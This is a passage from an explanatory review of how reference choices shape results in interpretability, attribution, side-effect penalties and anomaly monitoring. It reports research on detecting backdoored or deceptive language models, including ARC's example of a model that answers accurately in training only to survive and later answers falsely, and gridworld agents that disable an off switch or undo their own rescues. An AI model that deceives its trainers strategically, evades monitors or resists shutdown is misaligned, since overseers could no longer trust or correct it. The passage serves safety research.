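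None of these experiments varies the kinds of normal behaviour in the trusted set while keeping the language model and test questions fixed. Johnston and colleagues always used easy trusted questions, and when they changed the names, the test prompts changed too. Repeating their test with easy, hard and mixed trusted sets would show how many of the failures come from the choice of trusted set. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* lists the shift between trusted data and new normal data among the questions that still need study.

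### Planted and natural anomalies

Researchers plant anomalies because they can't reliably obtain models that deceive people without being deliberately trained to, and because they then know which cases are anomalous. But planted anomalies are probably easier to detect than many natural ones, because each has a consistent cue and a single abnormal behaviour that the model has been trained to produce. In the Gemma experiments, longer training on the backdoor made it easier for the Mahalanobis detector to find. Jenner worries most about a model that first behaves badly after deployment, without any training on that behaviour.

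Functional attribution may have a further advantage on backdoors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely on weights that hardly affect normal performance, or ordinary testing would expose it. They confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 weights. A deceptive model might use the same knowledge and planning for honest and dishonest answers, as ARC expects, so the correlations could stay high.

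Deception also makes it harder to assemble a trusted set. In ARC's example, a model gives accurate answers during training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. Those answers would pass any accuracy check and enter the trusted set, even though developers fear the motive behind them. The strategic reasoning would then count as normal, so a detector would have to notice the later decision to answer falsely.

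ARC regards backdoors as much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wants to draw, and proposes tests on behaviour that ordinary models already have. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The error could come from a gap in the model's own knowledge, or the model could have the correct information and predict that the character would not. A detector whose trusted set contained one kind of story would have to flag the other kind. These cases involve no planted cue, but researchers would need an independent way to tell which explanation applied to each story.

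## When to report, vary or justify the reference

Readers often can't tell from a published result which reference produced it. Miller and colleagues tabulated the methods of seven papers that patched language models, and no two methods were identical.

| Subject | Parts replaced | Source of replacement values | Token positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads and neurons | Original prompt | All | Restore the behaviour |
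| Factual recall | Layers | Original prompt | Specific | Restore the behaviour |
| Indirect objects | Heads (paths when finding the circuit) | Mean over altered prompts | Specific | Ablate everything else |
| Automated discovery (ACDC) | Connections | Altered prompt | All | Ablate everything else |
| Python documentation | Heads | Original prompt | All (specific when finding the circuit) | Restore the behaviour |
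| Comparing numbers | Paths | Altered prompt | All | Ablate everything else |
| Athletes' sports | Paths | Altered prompt | Specific | Ablate everything else |

The last two methods differ only in token positions, but when Miller and colleagues changed only those positions, the indirect-object circuit's score fell. Two of the papers also used one method to find their circuit and another to test it. Even a complete row doesn't identify the reference, because an "altered prompt" could be the same question with relabelled options or a different question.

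*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked whether ten interpretability papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section for them, six discussed them in part and four did not state them. *Position* also reports that no paper in a sample of 30 had such a section, but the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen one. The ten papers are better evidence, although one person coded them and they were not a random sample.

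Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, how they identified the cause and what they assumed. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components include every causal route, patching does not switch on dormant routes, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. The list does not include the choice of replacement value, so a paper could state all three assumptions without reporting its reference.

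Software defaults can also hide the choice. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on models with known answers, uses a baseline of zero unless it specifies another, because people typically consider zero neutral. Its correct answers depend on the same baseline, so a method run with a different but sensible baseline could score worse even if its attributions are right for that baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images.

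In circuit research, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) complain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that each paper's code has its own ablation built in, so scores from different papers are not comparable. A full description of a trained model would name the reference policy, β and any resets, as *ReviewGuard* does, but software defaults let developers train a model without naming its reference.

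### When reporting is enough

Suppose a train is late on a snowy day. If we ask why it was late today but not yesterday, the answer may be the snow. If we ask why it was late when today's other trains were on time, the answer may be a faulty door. Philosophers who defend contrastive theories of explanation, including Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton, hold that "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?" In Lipton's version, a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the contrasting case. Snow fell on all of today's trains, so it can't explain why only one was late.

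In feature attribution, the baseline is what the input is compared with. On the contrastive view, Integrated Gradients is right to give a blackbird's feathers no credit against a black baseline, but it would be wrong to conclude that their colour didn't matter to the model. Attributions that differ between two baselines don't conflict, because they describe different comparisons. Researchers who state the baseline tell readers which comparison the result describes.

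Sarpong and Commey take this position. They count dependence on the baseline as a fault in only two cases: when researchers do not state the baseline, and when they present the result as canonical, as if it were the only correct attribution. They propose a checklist of ten things to report:

- **The question:** the model and the output to be explained; what counts as a feature and how the results are displayed; and the baseline or reference distribution, with the number of samples.
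- **The method:** how it represents absent features; the path or sampling scheme; which axioms it satisfies; and the approximation error, with random seeds.
- **The evidence:** whether the attributions change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised; how faithful and stable the attributions are; and which known problems apply.

They fill in the checklist for two illustrative studies. For an image classifier, the baseline is a copy of the photograph with a Gaussian blur of 30 pixels, and the method takes 200 steps along a straight line. Anyone with the model and the photograph could repeat this calculation. For a credit model, the reference is 1,000 samples from the training data. Under approximation, they report no sampling error because the algorithm is exact, but it is exact only for those 1,000 samples. Hwang and colleagues found that redrawing the background samples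 can change which features rank first, so the credit study should report its random seed or repeat the calculation with other samples.

Describing the reference as "the training data" can also mislead. A lender can only find out whether someone defaults if it lends to them, so the data may exclude every applicant it refused. A reader could easily think the comparison was with applicants in general.

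Some questions determine the reference almost completely, leaving little to dispute once researchers have stated the question and how they weighted the reference data. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) studies a network that picks out signal events from background events in particle collisions. The researchers want to know what distinguishes signal from background, so they average over background events instead of using a baseline of zeros. The background comes from several processes that occur at different rates, so weighting each process by its rate gives a comparison with the background that the Large Hadron Collider actually produces. Someone who wanted to distinguish the signal from one particular process would use only that process.

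### When to vary the reference

Several references often fit the same question equally well. A researcher who reports one of them has been honest, but readers still don't know whether the others would have given the same result. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) points out that if a result is sensitive to choices that are all defensible, another team may fail to reproduce it even though neither team made an error.

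Multiverse analysis is a response to this problem in statistics. The analyst lists every decision that could reasonably have been made differently, runs all the combinations and reports all the results. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, traces the name to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues, who re-examined a study of whether women's fertility and relationship status together affect outcomes such as political attitudes. They considered what the original researchers might plausibly have done differently and presented between 120 and 210 versions of the analysis.

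*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) applied the method to machine learning and found that claims about which optimiser (the algorithm that updates a network's weights) works best were highly sensitive to the learning rate. Similarly, Liu, Liu and Cohan's reversal of the ranking of DPO and ORPO depended on β.

The number of analyses grows quickly. Five decisions with four options each give 1,024 (*Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis*, 2022). The options that Miller and colleagues list for ablating a circuit give 384 combinations, not counting different prompts or measures of success. Many of these combinations also test different things. Ablating a circuit should destroy the behaviour, while ablating everything else should preserve it, so averaging the two results would be meaningless.

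Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask analysts to first sort their decisions by whether the options are equivalent. If they are, the analyst should vary them. If one option is clearly better, the analyst should use only that one. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, the analyst can explore them but should not treat the combined results as a test.

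Ignoring this advice can hide a real effect. Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Only one of the 32 possible analyses, or about 3 percent, uses the better option for all five decisions. If that analysis finds an effect of 8 and the other 31 find none, the average effect is 0.25 and the median is zero.

Averaging over references has another drawback. In the earlier example with *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, averaging the contributions of *x*₁ from the two baselines gave its contribution relative to an equal mixture of them. There may be a good reason to use either baseline, but there is probably none to use the mixture. Giving both numbers and saying that the sign depends on the baseline is more informative.

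Counting results can mislead too. Rohrer and colleagues discuss an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely one. If an analyst tries nine slightly different blurs and one black image as baselines, the nine blur results may agree only because the blurs are similar. One alternative is to treat every result from a justified analysis as possible, however rare, but this works only if each analysis is in fact justified.

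Researchers also disagree about which analyses to include. In one case that Rohrer and colleagues describe, Orben and Przybylski ran a multiverse-style analysis on three datasets and concluded that the association between teenagers' well-being and digital technology use was small. Twenge and colleagues made different decisions with the same datasets and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. A multiverse also gives researchers more results to choose from, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that they could pick the one they want from many analyses produced by AI systems.

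Both problems are smaller when the analyst first decides which question to answer. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) runs separate multiverse analyses for two kinds of regression because they estimate different quantities. By the same logic, comparisons with all applicants and with approved applicants should be separate analyses, but comparisons with different random samples of approved applicants belong in the same analysis.

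Seth and colleagues built their CircuitKIT library partly along these lines. It reports each ablation method's result separately and distinguishes alterations that change a prompt's correct answer, such as swapping a name, from those that preserve it, such as a paraphrase. Only the first kind can help find a circuit by patching, because a prompt with the same answer provides no contrast. The second kind tests whether a circuit still works when the wording changes.

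### Justifying a baseline for side effects

Readers can look at several versions of an explanation, but developers have to deploy one trained system. If different references would produce systems that behave differently, developers need to justify the one they choose. Researchers who study side effects set a good example by judging each baseline on the behaviour it encourages.

Consider a robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly. It may break a vase on the way because its reward takes no account of vases. Designers can't list everything the robot should leave alone, so some subtract a general penalty for changing the environment. In the form used by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the robot receives

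reward − β · *d*(*s*, *s*′),

where *s* is the current state of the environment, *s*′ is a baseline state and *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s*′. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the value of the time saved, but the penalty for breaking eggs does not exceed the reward for making an omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines by looking for bad incentives that each would create.

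When the reference is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, an agent can be penalised for changes it did not cause. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a piece of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the environment can never return to its starting state, so the agent is penalised. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

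The **inaction** baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for letting that happen. But now imagine the belt is carrying a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline state, so an intact vase counts as a side effect at every later step. The agent's best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

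The **stepwise inaction** baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase. At the next step, the baseline already includes the rescue, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. The baseline changes as the agent acts, much as a reference policy changes when developers reset it during training.

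Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline as well, so the agent is never penalized. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen with and without the agent's latest action, assuming it does nothing afterward.

They also had to choose the measure *d*. Their proposal, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

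*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0).

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *z*, and *R*(*s*; *z*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *z*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. If there are 20 states and an action makes unreachable 3 that were reachable from the baseline state, the penalty is 3/20 before multiplying by β. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is then no larger than for breaking one, and no choice of baseline fixed this in the experiments.

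The experiments used gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as intended, and 0 means it showed the bad behaviour. The table gives results for the version of relative reachability in which states that take longer to reach count for less.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0: takes the sushi away | Near 1 |
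| Inaction | Near 1 | 0: puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The starting state and inaction each passed one test and failed the other, so either could have looked safe to a designer who ran only one test. On the test it failed, each did much worse than having no penalty.

A pass can also be misleading. With the simpler measure and the starting-state baseline, the agent did not take the sushi, but only because it could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever it did.

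In another test, the agent could disable its off switch. Every penalty with the starting-state baseline prevented this, but some with the inaction baseline did not. Krakovna and colleagues could not run their version of stepwise inaction in this environment, so the results do not show that stepwise inaction is the best baseline in every respect. The agents also had advantages that a real system would lack. The researchers chose β using a score of the agent's true performance, and a perfect simulator calculated what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

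Stepwise inaction still has a fault, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. The baseline therefore always includes a crash, and the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is difficult to define without knowing the task.

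### Where the proposals disagree

As an example of an attribution claim, suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused them a loan mainly because of their length of residence. The table gives the points for each factor, and applicants need 74 to pass.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 23 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 13 | 19 |
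| Repayment history | 30 | 32 | 35 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is on income (10 points) when compared with applicants who barely passed, but on length of residence (9 points) when compared with all applicants. Under the CFPB comment, the lender may use either method. The lender may also give the reason as just "length of residence", without explaining how this counted against the applicant or saying which comparison group it used.

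If reporting is enough, the lender can give either reason as long as it names the group. If the lender should vary the reference, it should give both reasons, which is still within the four that the comment regards as useful. But there is a good case for choosing the people who just passed, because the applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and the average of all applicants includes others it refused. Even if the lender names the group, it can still pick members of that group to hide something, as the biased-sampling attack showed, so an auditor should draw the sample.

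Reporting the reference makes a patching claim much easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87 percent of GPT-2's preference for the correct name, and readers who know the ablation method can tell what that number measures. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the ablation procedure precisely and considering what task the circuit should perform. Zero and mean ablation test for different tasks, and in the Tracr models each kind of reference had its own correct circuit.

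Varying the reference is informative if researchers first sort the decisions as Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest. The circuit consists of connections at specific token positions, so the test should ablate connections at those positions. A mean over 100 prompts is a more precise estimate than a mean over seven, so there is no reason to include both. It is less clear whether to use means or resampled values, or which names to put in the counterfactual prompts, so those are the choices to vary. This leaves a handful of tests instead of 384. The choice of reference needs to be justified if someone relies on the circuit to edit the model or to argue that the model is safe.

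Suppose developers say that a KL penalty prevented reward hacking in their chatbot. Even a complete report of the reference policy, β and the absence of resets would not be enough, because the claim could still be misleading if the reference policy already flattered users.

Varying the reference would be informative but would take a lot of compute. The best β depends on the reference, so a fair comparison of three references with five values of β each requires 15 training runs. Developers could do this with small models, but Liu, Liu and Cohan's results differed even between two models of the same size. For a large model, the practical alternative is to justify the choice as Krakovna and colleagues did, by listing the bad behaviour that the reference might permit and then testing for it. Many of these tests can start with the reference policy, before any training.

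Suppose a monitor finds nothing unusual about a model's answer, and the developers decide to act on it. They can report where the trusted set came from, how large it is and how they checked it. They can also score the answer against several trusted sets. It is safer to examine any answer that at least one set flags than to average the scores, because an average could hide a warning from one set. But if each of five sets flags 5 percent of normal answers, people will have to examine between 5 and 25 percent of normal answers.

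But agreement among the sets alone would not justify trusting the answer. If the model answered accurately during training only for strategic reasons, as in ARC's example, every trusted set would contain the same reasoning, so adding more sets of the same kind would not help. The developers need separate evidence of why the model gave the answers they trust, and nobody yet has a reliable way to get it.
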